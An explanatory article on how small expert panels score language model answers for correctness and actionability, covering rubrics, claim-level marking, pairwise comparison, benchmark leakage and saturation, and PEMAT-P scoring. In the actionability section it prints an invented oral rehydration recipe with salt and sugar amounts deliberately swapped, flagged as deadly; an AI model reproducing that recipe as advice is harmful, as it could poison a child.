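# Small expert panels as raters of language model answers: correctness, actionability and the limits of their judgement

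## What is an expert panel rating, and why use one instead of a benchmark?

An expert panel rating is a test in which a few specialists, usually between two and ten, score answers written by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most published studies come from health care, so most of the raters are doctors, but the method suits any field where mistakes are serious and only a trained reader would notice them. Researchers mainly want to know whether the answers are right and whether a non-specialist could act on them.

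In an invented example, three experts each read the same 40 answers from one model and score every answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and again for actionability, producing 240 scores. Each answer is an *item*, and each quality scored is a *criterion*. Correctness means that the answer is true and fits accepted professional guidance. Actionability means that the intended reader can tell from the answer what to do and is able to do it. The 1-to-5 scale is a *Likert scale*, an ordered series of ratings, ideally with a description in words for each step. Real studies use similar methods. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, researchers scored answers to 36 patient questions about a bone disease of the hip, using a five-point scale for accuracy and a seven-item checklist for actionability.

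### From questions to scores

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe their procedure more fully than most in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*. The disorder is a rare autoimmune disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. To find out what patients ask about it, the team collected about 150 common questions from three Chinese health websites, merged the duplicates and added the priorities of the 2025 national guideline, which left 35 candidates. Three specialists rated each candidate for relevance, and the team kept 20 questions that all three scored 4 or more out of 5.

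The same three specialists later scored the answers. This is convenient, but the model is never asked a question that the panel thinks unimportant, even if patients ask it often. Other studies use different methods. In *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety* (2026), six geriatricians scored each candidate question by how often they heard it in practice. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a study of questions about a clinical guideline, the three reviewers did not help write the questions.

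In March 2026 Li and colleagues put their 20 questions to six models, in Chinese, with web search off and a new session for every question. They then removed the model names from the 120 answers, gave them the same layout and numbered them at random. This is *blinding*, which means hiding from raters which model or person wrote an answer, but it can be incomplete. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study on human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind most cervical cancer. The team acknowledged that their raters might have recognised a model by its wording, tone or formatting. Length is also hard to disguise. In Li and colleagues' study, answers from the model Qwen-3.5-plus averaged 2,126 Chinese characters and those from Claude-4.6-Sonnet averaged 971. Qwen also came first for completeness,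 and Li and colleagues warn that length may have helped it.

Before scoring began, the specialists attended a training session and received a manual that defined each criterion and gave examples. Some teams also have their raters practise first. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026), four laboratory physicians practised on 20 blood-count reports, repeating the exercise until they reached consensus and a statistical measure of their agreement passed a set threshold.

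Li's three specialists then worked alone, each reading all 120 answers in a different random order. They scored each answer on accuracy, completeness, readability, safety and "humanity", meaning regard for the patient's feelings. Each specialist gave 600 scores in total.

Someone then has to turn several opinions into one result, and the rule matters more than it may seem. Suppose that in the 40-answer case two experts give an answer 5 for correctness, while the third has noticed a wrong dose and gives it 2. The average is 4, which looks respectable. A majority vote makes it 5. A fourth expert, brought in to settle the disagreement, might look up the dose and side with the 2. All these rules are in use:

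- Li and colleagues averaged. Hao and colleagues averaged their five experts' Likert scores, but took a majority vote on whether an answer contained a major error or could cause harm.
- In *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model*, a study of glaucoma questions, three specialists' most common rating stood, and if all three differed the answer got the lowest.
- In *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, a fourth reviewer decided wherever the first three disagreed.

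The last step is to report the scores. Li and colleagues found Gemini-3.1-pro best for accuracy, at 3.97 out of 5, and Kimi-2.5 worst, at 3.57. Their safety scores show why a mean shouldn't be reported alone. Every model averaged between 3.85 and 3.98, and the published means and standard deviations are consistent with a panel that gave 336 fours, 24 threes and no fives. The manual defined a five as completely safe, with no potential risks. We can't tell from the average whether the specialists saw some slight risk in every answer or would never call any medical advice completely safe.

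Many reports omit even basic details. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) drew on a review of 137 early studies, fewer than 40% of which reported key details such as the date of the questioning or the number of chat sessions. The guideline's checklist has 12 items and 39 sub-items, including the exact model version, the prompts, the evaluators and the sample size.

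### Two things called reliability

Papers in this field use "reliability" for two properties. *Rating reliability* is how far the same answers would get the same scores from other raters, or from the same rater on another day. *Model reliability* is how consistently a model gives good answers across questions, wordings and repeated runs. Li and colleagues use the word for agreement among their specialists, while others use it for the trustworthiness of the model's answers. Either property can be high when the other is low. For example, the three experts could agree about all 40 answers, and the model could still give worse answers on another run.

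Hao and colleagues measured both how well the raters agreed and how consistently the models performed. Five gynaecologists rated every answer, so the team could calculate their agreement, which was poor for any single rater. The team also put each of 15 questions to each model three times. Out of a possible 25 points, ChatGPT-5.5 Instant averaged 21.4, 21.8 and 21.6 over the three rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 21.6, 19.4 and 21.1. ChatGPT looks steadier, but a model with steady scores can still repeatedly give answers that experts consider potentially harmful. One question asked whether a positive test for HPV type 16 or 18, the types most likely to cause cancer, definitely calls for a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. The majority of the panel judged all three of ChatGPT's answers to that question potentially harmful.

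A score also needs *validity*, which means that it measures what people take it to measure. Raters may agree, and a model may answer consistently, while the scores mostly reflect how fluent and confident the text sounds. *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety* had ten raters score "perceived accuracy", or how correct a statement seemed to them given their experience, and explicitly did not aim to establish objective correctness. Most studies drop the word "perceived", though their raters are often doing much the same thing.

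### Why not a benchmark?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, usually with an answer key so that a computer can mark the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmarks are cheap to run and can be very large, but researchers usually give four reasons for paying specialists instead.

The most basic reason to use an expert panel is that real answers can't be marked against a single answer key. A patient who asks what to do about a positive test gets several paragraphs, and every sentence can be true while the answer leaves out the most important point. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* that multiple-choice tests miss this, because users expect a model to write an answer, not pick one. They also cite a review of 519 health care studies in which only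 5% used real patient data. In response, they wrote 500 new clinical cases and had physicians compare the models' answers blind.

The results of that exercise call for some caution. Three of the four authors work for John Snow Labs, which trains medical language models, and the physicians preferred one of the company's models to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The paper describes the physicians as externally hired in one passage and as employees in another. Its argument about multiple choice holds either way, but a panel is not independent if its members work for the company whose model they are rating.

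A high benchmark score may also reflect memory, if the text a model learned from included the benchmark's questions and answers. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 MMLU questions for signs of such leakage and found them in 13.8% of the questions overall and 66.7% of those on philosophy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced whole test questions along with reference answers they had not been shown during the test. When the researchers gave no credit for those items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

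A panel can write new questions and has no answer key to leak, but this protection is only partial. Li and colleagues took many of their questions from public websites, where doctors may well have answered them already. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how a model handles something new, though it hardly matters to a patient.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce, to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or higher, meaning that the top five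 models were within about 0.6 standard errors of one another. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several models have passed 90 on MMLU, and the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Saturation may be why, though the paper notes that a developer may omit a score for other reasons.

Saturation is a weaker argument for small panels than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with open-ended answers and those with fixed choices, so free-text answers alone do not prevent it. Expert-curated benchmarks saturated less than others of similar age, which supports involving specialists. But larger test sets also saturated less, and panels use very small ones. Panel scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. The ten geriatric specialists, for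 example, gave 50 ChatGPT answers a median accuracy of 4.32 out of 5.

The remaining reason to use a panel is that many narrow subjects have no benchmark. Nobody is likely to build one for the questions people ask about a rare disease of the optic nerve, but three willing specialists can rate answers to those questions in weeks. Hao and colleagues chose their topic because earlier researchers had concentrated on cervical cancer screening and treatment and had given little attention to the anxious consultation that follows a positive HPV test.

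### What a panel gives up

The most obvious drawback of an expert panel is that it covers fewer questions than a benchmark, because experts' time is limited. The benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied have from a few dozen to several hundred thousand test items, while Hao and colleagues used 15 questions and Li and colleagues used 20. Ye and colleagues used only 100 of their 220 suitable blood-count cases, partly to reduce the workload. Even so, each of their four physicians had to give 9,000 scores. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of how researchers evaluate medical summaries, concludes that the cost and scarcity of clinicians make frequent, rapid evaluations impractical.

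Panel ratings are also harder to repeat than benchmarks. A laboratory can rerun a benchmark on the day a new model appears, but a panel has to reconvene, perhaps with different members, and by then the old model may no longer be available. Hao and colleagues could not confirm that their two chatbots stayed the same during the two weeks of collection. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which put 61 questions about a common vaginal infection to five chatbots, states that its findings describe particular answers from a five-day period and do not establish a stable ranking.

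Comparing panel studies is harder still, because each team uses its own questions, criteria and raters. Benchmark results can also differ between studies. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reran 14 tests from HELM, an earlier evaluation suite. The new model scores had an average rank correlation with the original ones of 0.74 on the ten tests the paper kept and only 0.25 on the four it excluded. Rerunning the tests exposed this discrepancy, but there is no such check when two panels reach different verdicts on different questions.

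### How common the practice is

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, August 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people rated health answers from language models. Yang, Ko and Woo use "reliability" to mean the trustworthiness of the answers. They searched for studies from 2016 onward, but the earliest that qualified dates from 2023. All but one of the 71 studies tested ChatGPT.

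Most panels were small, with five members or fewer in 47 of the 71 studies and only one or two in 22 of those. In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. Twenty-four studies used five-point Likert scales, another 23 used a *rubric* (a written set of scoring rules) that the researchers had devised for that study, and 14 combined several methods. Only two relied solely on a validated instrument, a questionnaire tested in earlier research.

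Fifty-six studies scored some form of accuracy, 20 looked at whether the advice was actionable, and only eight checked whether a model gave consistent answers when asked the same thing again. Most of this literature therefore provides little evidence about model reliability in the sense used above. Definitions also varied. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" meant relevance in one study, completeness in another and clarity in a third, and that five studies did not define their criteria at all.

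Researchers most often named the subjectivity of raters as a weakness of their studies. In studies of clinical decisions, the next most common limitation was having too few raters. In studies of information for the public, researchers more often cited a narrow choice of raters and the lack of standard measures. Some teams reported that raters had interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to distinguish neighbouring points on the scale. Yang and colleagues also criticise some studies for having clinicians judge how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would seem to patients, which their training does not equip them to know.

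A count of reported limitations depends on which ones authors think to report. Only one of the 71 studies mentioned that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Few teams asked even the same question twice, so most had no way of finding this out.

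## How do experts decide whether an answer is correct?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a Tor bridge can hide their use of Tor when a government could presumably find the same bridge. Tor is a network that conceals which websites people visit by sending their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. The addresses of most relays are public, so a government can block them or watch for connections to them. A bridge is a relay whose address is not on the public list.

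An invented answer might read: "A bridge hides your use of Tor because it encrypts your traffic. Governments can ask for bridges too, and some block the ones they find. But the Tor Project hands out only a few at a time, so it is hard to get a full list." The second and third sentences are true, but the first gives the wrong reason. Tor also encrypts traffic to ordinary relays, and governments can still spot it. Whether this mistake affects the score depends partly on which of four common procedures the experts use to mark answers.

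### An overall score

The simplest procedure is to read the whole answer and choose a point on a Likert scale. The ten geriatricians in *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety* rated 50 answers this way, all written by ChatGPT 5.1 in November 2025. The research team treated each answer as a single statement, even if it contained several claims. The raters chose one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for each answer's accuracy, relevance and potential harm. They saw no numbers, and the team later converted the labels to scores from 1 to 5.

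This method is quick, and it lets raters respond to problems that nobody listed in advance, such as a missing warning or a misleading emphasis. But the score doesn't record what they noticed. One expert might spot the false explanation in the Tor answer and give it 2. Another might spot it too, but decide that the practical message is sound and give it 4. A third might miss the mistake and also give it 4, and nobody reading the results could tell the second expert from the third.

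These ratings measure only perceived accuracy. Measuring accuracy against a source would have required comparing each answer with a clinical guideline. The team warns that fluent text can earn good ratings despite subtle mistakes, and cites psychological research suggesting that people more readily believe statements that are easy to process.

The study also found no answer with both a median accuracy below 3 and a median harm above 3. This is limited evidence that the answers were safe, because the same people rated both accuracy and harm. If a wrong dose looked right to most of the panel, the answer would get good marks for both accuracy and safety. The team also thinks that using common questions probably favoured well-established and comparatively safe topics.

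Perceived accuracy has some value, since an experienced geriatrician has read the guidelines and seen many patients. Sometimes there is also no settled source to check an answer against. For example, guidelines differ on when to start drug treatment for osteoporosis, and the raters disagreed more than usual about the potential harm of answers about treating that disease.

### Marking each claim

A more careful procedure is to split the answer into separate claims, mark each one true or false, and report the share that are true. The instructions for physicians in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) define a claim as a single medical fact that a reader can check independently. A sentence that calls metformin the first-choice drug for type 2 diabetes contains one claim. If it adds that metformin lowers HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 1 to 1.5%, it contains two. Phrases such as "the evidence suggests"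 don't count as claims.

Splitting sentences into separate facts can introduce mistakes, so some teams check the results. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts reviewed 20 sentences and the 46 facts extracted from them. They judged whether each fact was faithful to its sentence, and whether it was complete, incomplete or several facts in one. They also looked for anything the splitting had left out or repeated.

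The main advantage of this procedure is that a rater can't skim past a false statement in the middle of a good paragraph. The main drawback is the labour it takes. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 276 medical answers that physicians had already marked this way. Those answers contained 5,755 claims, or about 21 each.

Claim-by-claim marking would probably miss the mistake in the Tor answer. The answer splits into six claims:

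- A bridge hides the use of Tor.
- A bridge encrypts traffic.
- Governments can ask for bridges.
- Some governments block the bridges they find.
- The Tor Project hands out only a few at a time.
- It is hard to get a full list.

All six claims are true, so the answer scores 100%. The false part was the word "because", which was lost when the answer was split into claims. Iqbal and colleagues warn of this problem and avoid it by keeping related clauses together in larger units called snippets, which reduced the 5,755 claims to 2,524 units. A false claim can go unnoticed among true ones in a larger unit, so the team kept isolated false claims separate.

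Raters also need to see the question. Iqbal and colleagues had specialists in biomedical language processing label every snippet twice, once as a general statement and once for the particular patient or question. These annotators could see the physicians' original marks. The two labels differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. The annotators marked 13.6% of snippets false in general but only 10.5% false in context, which implies that about 100 of the 124 were wrong as general statements but right for the patient or question. For example, "halve the dose" is bad general advice, but it may be right for someone with kidney disease.

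Splitting an answer into claims has two further weaknesses, even if it is done perfectly. Raters can only mark the claims an answer contains, so it loses no marks for leaving out a vital warning. A simple percentage also gives every claim the same weight, so an answer with 20 true claims and one recommending a fatal dose would score 95%.

### A rubric of yes-or-no criteria

A rubric deals with both weaknesses by listing in advance what an answer should and should not contain, and how much each item matters. The rater then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, presents yes-or-no criteria as a response to the subjectivity of Likert scales. Its largest example is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians.

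The Tor question comes from *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), a similar project in another field. Six researchers, each with more than ten years' experience in that field, adapted 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security from Reddit posts and wrote a separate rubric for each.

For each question, one researcher drafted the rubric's factual criteria, drawing on their own knowledge, companies' support pages, other online sources and hands-on tests. They could also start from a draft by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and look at two models' answers to the question. A second expert in the topic then checked the rubric, often doing more research and making extensive changes. The team also compared rubrics for similar questions, so that the same advice would earn the same credit. Finally, the first researcher used the rubric to score one model's answer, and a second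 researcher reviewed that score until the two agreed.

Experts mostly decide what is correct before scoring begins. The prompt for Gemini's drafts of the criteria required each criterion to contain the right answer, as in "States that blocking is possible" rather than "States whether or not blocking is possible". A rater then only has to check whether the answer says this. An expert who starts from a model's draft may overlook something the model left out.

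Each criterion is worth 1, 2, 3 or 5 points. An answer earns points by including the statements that the experts want and by avoiding the ones they consider confusing or harmful. There is no partial credit. The final score is:

(points for desirable statements included + points for undesirable statements avoided) ÷ maximum possible points

The table applies the factual criteria for the Tor question to the invented answer. The "pluggable transports" in the second row are add-ons that disguise Tor traffic as something else.

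| Statement in the rubric | Points available | Invented answer | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a comprehensive list of bridges is slow or difficult | 5 for including | Included | 5 |
| Pluggable transports, such as obfs4 and Snowflake, disguise Tor traffic | 5 for including | Left out | 0 |
| Governments can obtain and block bridges | 3 for including | Included | 3 |
| Governments can easily block all connections to bridges | 3 for avoiding | Avoided | 3 |
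| Bridges do not conceal the use of Tor | 5 for avoiding | Avoided | 5 |
| Total | 21 | | 16 |

The factual score is 16 out of 21, or 76%. Meiklejohn and colleagues add the same six criteria about delivery to every rubric. An answer can earn 3 points for putting the most important information first and another 10 for avoiding five faults: too much information (2), too many things to do (3), unprofessional language (1), an overly commanding tone (2) and exaggerated claims about how well something works (2). If the invented answer earned all 13, its final score would be 29 out of 34, or 85%.

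That is a high score for an answer whose first sentence is wrong. The rubric caught the missing information about pluggable transports, which claim-by-claim marking would not have done. But it has no criterion about encryption, so a rater who noticed the false explanation would have nowhere to record it. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics cannot include every misconception.

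Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took a model's answers to medical questions, had another model insert one clinically important error into each, and used language models to score both versions against the same rubric. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error got the same score as the safe original. A doctor would surely have noticed some of the errors, but a doctor who could only tick the listed criteria would have had the same difficulty penalising them.

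The same team also examined which criteria help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, using 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one incorrect. They calculated how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 would mean the rubric was no help. With highly specific rubrics, the result for the hardest pairs was 0.792. When they removed the criteria that checked particular facts, it fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A rubric is therefore most useful when its writers foresee which facts an answer might get wrong. Farrow and colleagues could catch more errors by adding criteria for known types of mistake, but the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers.

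*HelpBench* also gives points for avoiding undesirable statements, so even an answer that said nothing would score. On the Tor question, it would earn 8 factual points and 10 for delivery, or 18 out of 34 (53%). The team chose to reward avoidance instead of deducting points so that every score would fall between 0 and 1, but as a result an answer can score about half without giving any useful information.

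In one of the team's worked examples, a user describes deleting sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault and then shredding the vault, and asks whether all these steps are necessary. Moving the files can leave recoverable copies outside the vault, but the model missed this serious flaw and called the method "thorough". Its answer scored 24 out of 43, or 56%, while giving no answer would have scored 42%. The score included 3 points for putting the most important information first, although that information was the false reassurance.

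### Choosing the better of two answers

In a blind pairwise comparison, experts see two unlabelled answers and choose the better one, without needing a scale or a list of criteria. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used this method at OpenAI in *GDPval* to compare models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. For each of 220 tasks, they had a piece of work by an experienced professional. Graders from the same occupation read the original request and any accompanying files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choices in detail.

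Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders needed an average of 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, while a professional took about 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. The team collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take one person nearly a full working year, although ranking several pieces of work together would save some time.

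Comparisons are good at revealing differences that are easy to see but hard to define in advance. Their great weakness is that they are only relative. An expert who compared the invented Tor answer with one claiming that bridges don't hide the use of Tor at all would reasonably prefer the invented answer, and the results would record a win without showing that both answers contained a mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their estimates of how much time and money models could save have a version of this problem, because they ignore the possibility that the professional's work was also unsatisfactory.

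A loss is just as hard to interpret. The team asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. A similar check on the wins would show how many were unfit for use.

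Preferences also mix correctness with everything else people like. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and was particularly strong on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy, so the overall ranking could easily have misled a reader who wanted to know which model made fewer mistakes.

The blinding was imperfect too. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, because changing them would have meant grading text the model had not produced.

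### When the expert is wrong

All four procedures depend on the experts being right. Experts' mistakes are easiest to detect in subjects such as physics, where an answer is often a number that others can recalculate. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. The team first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, all of the disputed answers were found to be right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

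Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They recruited physicists to audit questions from six benchmarks and traced the source of 308 errors. The question or the reference answer was wrong in 194 cases, an automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model was wrong in the remaining 19.

Some of the benchmarks used public exercises and exams, so not all of the faulty material came from specialists. But experts wrote the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems, and the question or reference answer was at fault in 86 of 98 cases. Authors can easily overlook many such faults. In another expert-written benchmark, one problem required the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, although the choice changes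 the answer by a factor of four.

This problem becomes more important as models improve. With a very good model, most of the answers a panel rejects may be correct. Suppose that experts catch every mistake but also wrongly reject 3% of correct answers. If a model gets 30 answers out of 100 wrong, the experts will reject about 32, and only two of those will be false alarms. If the model gets one wrong, they will reject about four, and three will be false alarms.

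The physics audits, however, are biased in the other direction. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Chandra and colleagues likewise describe rechecking answers they had first judged wrong. Such a search can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it will miss wrong answers that were marked correct.

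Experts' mistakes are harder to detect in health advice or digital security, where there is rarely a single number to recalculate. A doctor whose knowledge is out of date may give a correct answer a low rating, and nobody will have a particular reason to question the rating.

### Checking the experts' verdicts

The most direct remedy is to have raters look things up and record which source they used and when. Other people can then check a judgement that would otherwise rest on perceived accuracy. Checking takes time, especially when the answer is a long argument. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that experts often have to work through a solution before they can spot a logical error. The date matters because sources go out of date. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that apps change their menus and features quickly, so advice that was correct when they wrote a rubric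 may later be wrong.

Raters should also be able to say that they cannot assess an answer. The geriatricians' scale had no such option, only "neutral" in the middle. Anyone who chose "neutral" because they didn't know would have added a 3 to the average, as if they had judged the answer's accuracy to be middling.

Raters may withhold a verdict for two reasons, and it helps to offer these as separate options. Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Iqbal and colleagues used HealthFC, a collection of 750 health claims, 423 of which were labelled "insufficient evidence". A chatbot's answer is at fault if it states such a claim confidently. In other cases, the rater lacks the right knowledge, which isn't evidence for or against the answer. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of the 70 problems in one benchmark unaudited because they didn't have enough people with the necessary expertise.

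A second review can catch individual lapses, and the physics audit is a good model. Ansari and colleagues matched each problem to a physicist from the relevant subfield, who first checked whether the question made sense and the reference answer was correct, and then judged the model's answer, accepting equivalent forms. Reviewers should preferably not know the first verdict. When OpenAI's experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they had to choose an option worded as disagreement with the original grader if they preferred the model's work, which may have discouraged some from choosing it.

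When experts disagree, someone has to adjudicate. In *HelpBench*, the two researchers discussed each disagreement until they resolved it. Discussion helps when one person has seen something the other missed, but the more senior or confident person may simply prevail, so it is worth saving the original scores. An adjudicator will learn more by asking both sides for evidence than by just casting a deciding vote. Sometimes both views are defensible, as with the differing guidelines on osteoporosis drugs.

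Adjudication can't help when all the experts make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to resolve. The errors in *TheoPhysEval* were found only because a model's answers contradicted the specialists' solutions. To find shared mistakes, a panel has to recheck some of the answers everyone agreed on, including those everyone marked correct.

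## How do experts judge whether a non-specialist could act on an answer?

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do for a toddler with diarrhoea, and it answers, "The main danger is dehydration, so adequate fluid replacement is essential." A paediatrician would mark this correct, but the parent still wouldn't know which fluid to give, how much, or when the child needs a doctor.

Another invented answer has the opposite fault, and nobody should follow it: "Stir six level teaspoons of salt and half a teaspoon of sugar into a litre of clean water. After each loose stool, give your child 10 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, in small sips. Go to hospital if you notice any of these: no wet nappy for six hours, sunken eyes, unusual drowsiness." A parent could start within minutes with what is in the kitchen, but the amounts of salt and sugar are swapped, and that much salt could kill a small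 child.

The vague answer is correct but not actionable, while the recipe is actionable but wrong, so a panel needs to score the two qualities separately. Actionability itself has four parts:

- The answer names an action. "Adequate fluid replacement" is a goal, whereas "stir", "give" and "go to hospital" are actions.
- It splits the action into steps that the reader can follow in order.
- The reader has the means to carry out the steps, including the money, time, equipment and skill. The recipe is no use to a family without clean water.
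- It explains when to seek help, because home treatment can fail.

An expert can check most of what makes an answer actionable by reading it carefully. It is harder to judge whether the reader has the means to act on it, because that depends on who the reader is.

### A checklist for leaflets

Health researchers often score actionability with the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool for print, or PEMAT-P, which Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach introduced in 2014 for leaflets and similar materials. It has 17 items on understandability, such as whether the text uses everyday language and has informative headings, and seven on actionability. Raters answer each item with "agree", "disagree" or, where the rules allow it, "not applicable". The score is the percentage of applicable items that they mark "agree".

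The table applies the seven actionability items to the dangerous recipe.

| Actionability item | Rating |
|---|---|
| Identifies at least one action the reader can take | Agree |
| Addresses the reader directly | Agree |
| Breaks actions into manageable, explicit steps | Agree |
| Provides a practical tool, such as a checklist, wherever one could help | Agree (the list of danger signs) |
| Gives simple instructions or an example for any calculation | Disagree |
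| Explains how to use any chart or table | Not applicable |
| Uses visual aids wherever they would make the instructions easier to follow | Disagree |

The answer meets four of the six applicable items, so it scores 67% and falls below the customary pass mark of 70%. Adding the sentence "A child who weighs 10 kilograms needs 100 millilitres" would change the rating for the calculation to "agree" and raise the score to 83%. The answer would then pass, though the recipe could still kill the child. PEMAT-P has no items on accuracy, so a pass is no evidence that advice is safe.

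It also has no actionability item about when to seek help. The danger signs received a mark only because they work as a checklist. A stricter rater might have wanted a measuring chart as well and marked that item "disagree", which would have lowered the original score to 50%.

With so few items, the real pass mark also depends on how many apply. If three apply, an answer has to satisfy all of them, because two out of three is only 67%. If four apply, it has to satisfy three (75%), and if five apply, four (80%). Researchers disagree on how much authority the 70% mark has. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline*, attribute it to the tool's developers and use it to judge chatbots. Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study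 of dental questions, avoided unvalidated cut-offs.

### Why chatbots score anywhere from 0% to almost 100%

The lowest actionability scores come from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and child mortality*. In September 2024, they gave four chatbots 25 popular Google searches related to the leading causes of death in children under five. Four paediatricians gave the answers a median of 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but each chatbot's median actionability was between 0 and 20%. The team suggests that the models may have been too cautious to give specific instructions, or poor at turning medical knowledge into steps.

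A simpler explanation is that many of the questions didn't call for an action. Only three of the 25 were explicitly about treatment or testing. Others included "When is world prematurity day", "Birth asphyxia meaning" and "Prematurity icd 10", which is a search for a diagnostic code. The right answer to the first is just a date, but the raters still had to score whether it identified an action, because PEMAT-P doesn't allow "not applicable" for that item.

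Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, report some of the highest actionability scores. The 40 questions were about eating and drinking with braces or clear aligners, where almost any useful answer includes something to do or avoid. Two dentists rated 160 answers from four chatbot services. The median actionability score was 100% for every service, but the means ranged from 66% for Gemini Pro to 99.6% for ChatGPT Plus. Actionability scores also clustered near the top of the scale in a study of managerial advice.

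Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan collected their answers in May 2026, so better models may explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. In *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, Stephenson-Moe, Behers and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about heart damage from cancer drugs in August 2024, a month before the child mortality answers were collected. They used ChatGPT 3.5, an older version than the one in the child mortality study, yet it scored 75% for actionability, as did Copilot and Gemini. Meta AI scored 50%.

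Two of the chemotherapy team's decisions probably raised the chatbots' scores. The team pasted each chatbot's answers to ten questions into one document and scored it as a whole, so one clear action anywhere in the document satisfied the item on identifying an action. The paediatricians, by contrast, judged every answer separately. The chemotherapy team also dropped the items on visual aids because the chatbots had produced only text. Three chatbots each satisfied three of the four remaining items. If the team had kept the item on visual aids that help the reader act, and marked it "disagree", those chatbots would have scored three out of five, or 60%, and failed.

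The same arithmetic may explain an odd result in the diabetes study. Huang and colleagues had six specialists rate answers to 124 questions from a Chinese guide for patients. ERNIE Bot 4.5 Turbo, a Chinese model, had a median actionability of 75%, while ChatGPT-4.1, Claude-4.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each had 60%. Since 75% is three items out of four and 60% is three out of five, ERNIE may have satisfied no more items than the others and passed because the raters counted one fewer as applicable. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that ERNIE's training suited it to Chinese patients, who expect practical guidance.

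Each model's scores also barely varied, and Claude's standard deviation was zero. The questions ranged from basic facts about diabetes to diet, exercise and drugs, so Claude's answers to all 124 probably were not equally easy to act on. The raters may have given each model's usual style the same marks every time.

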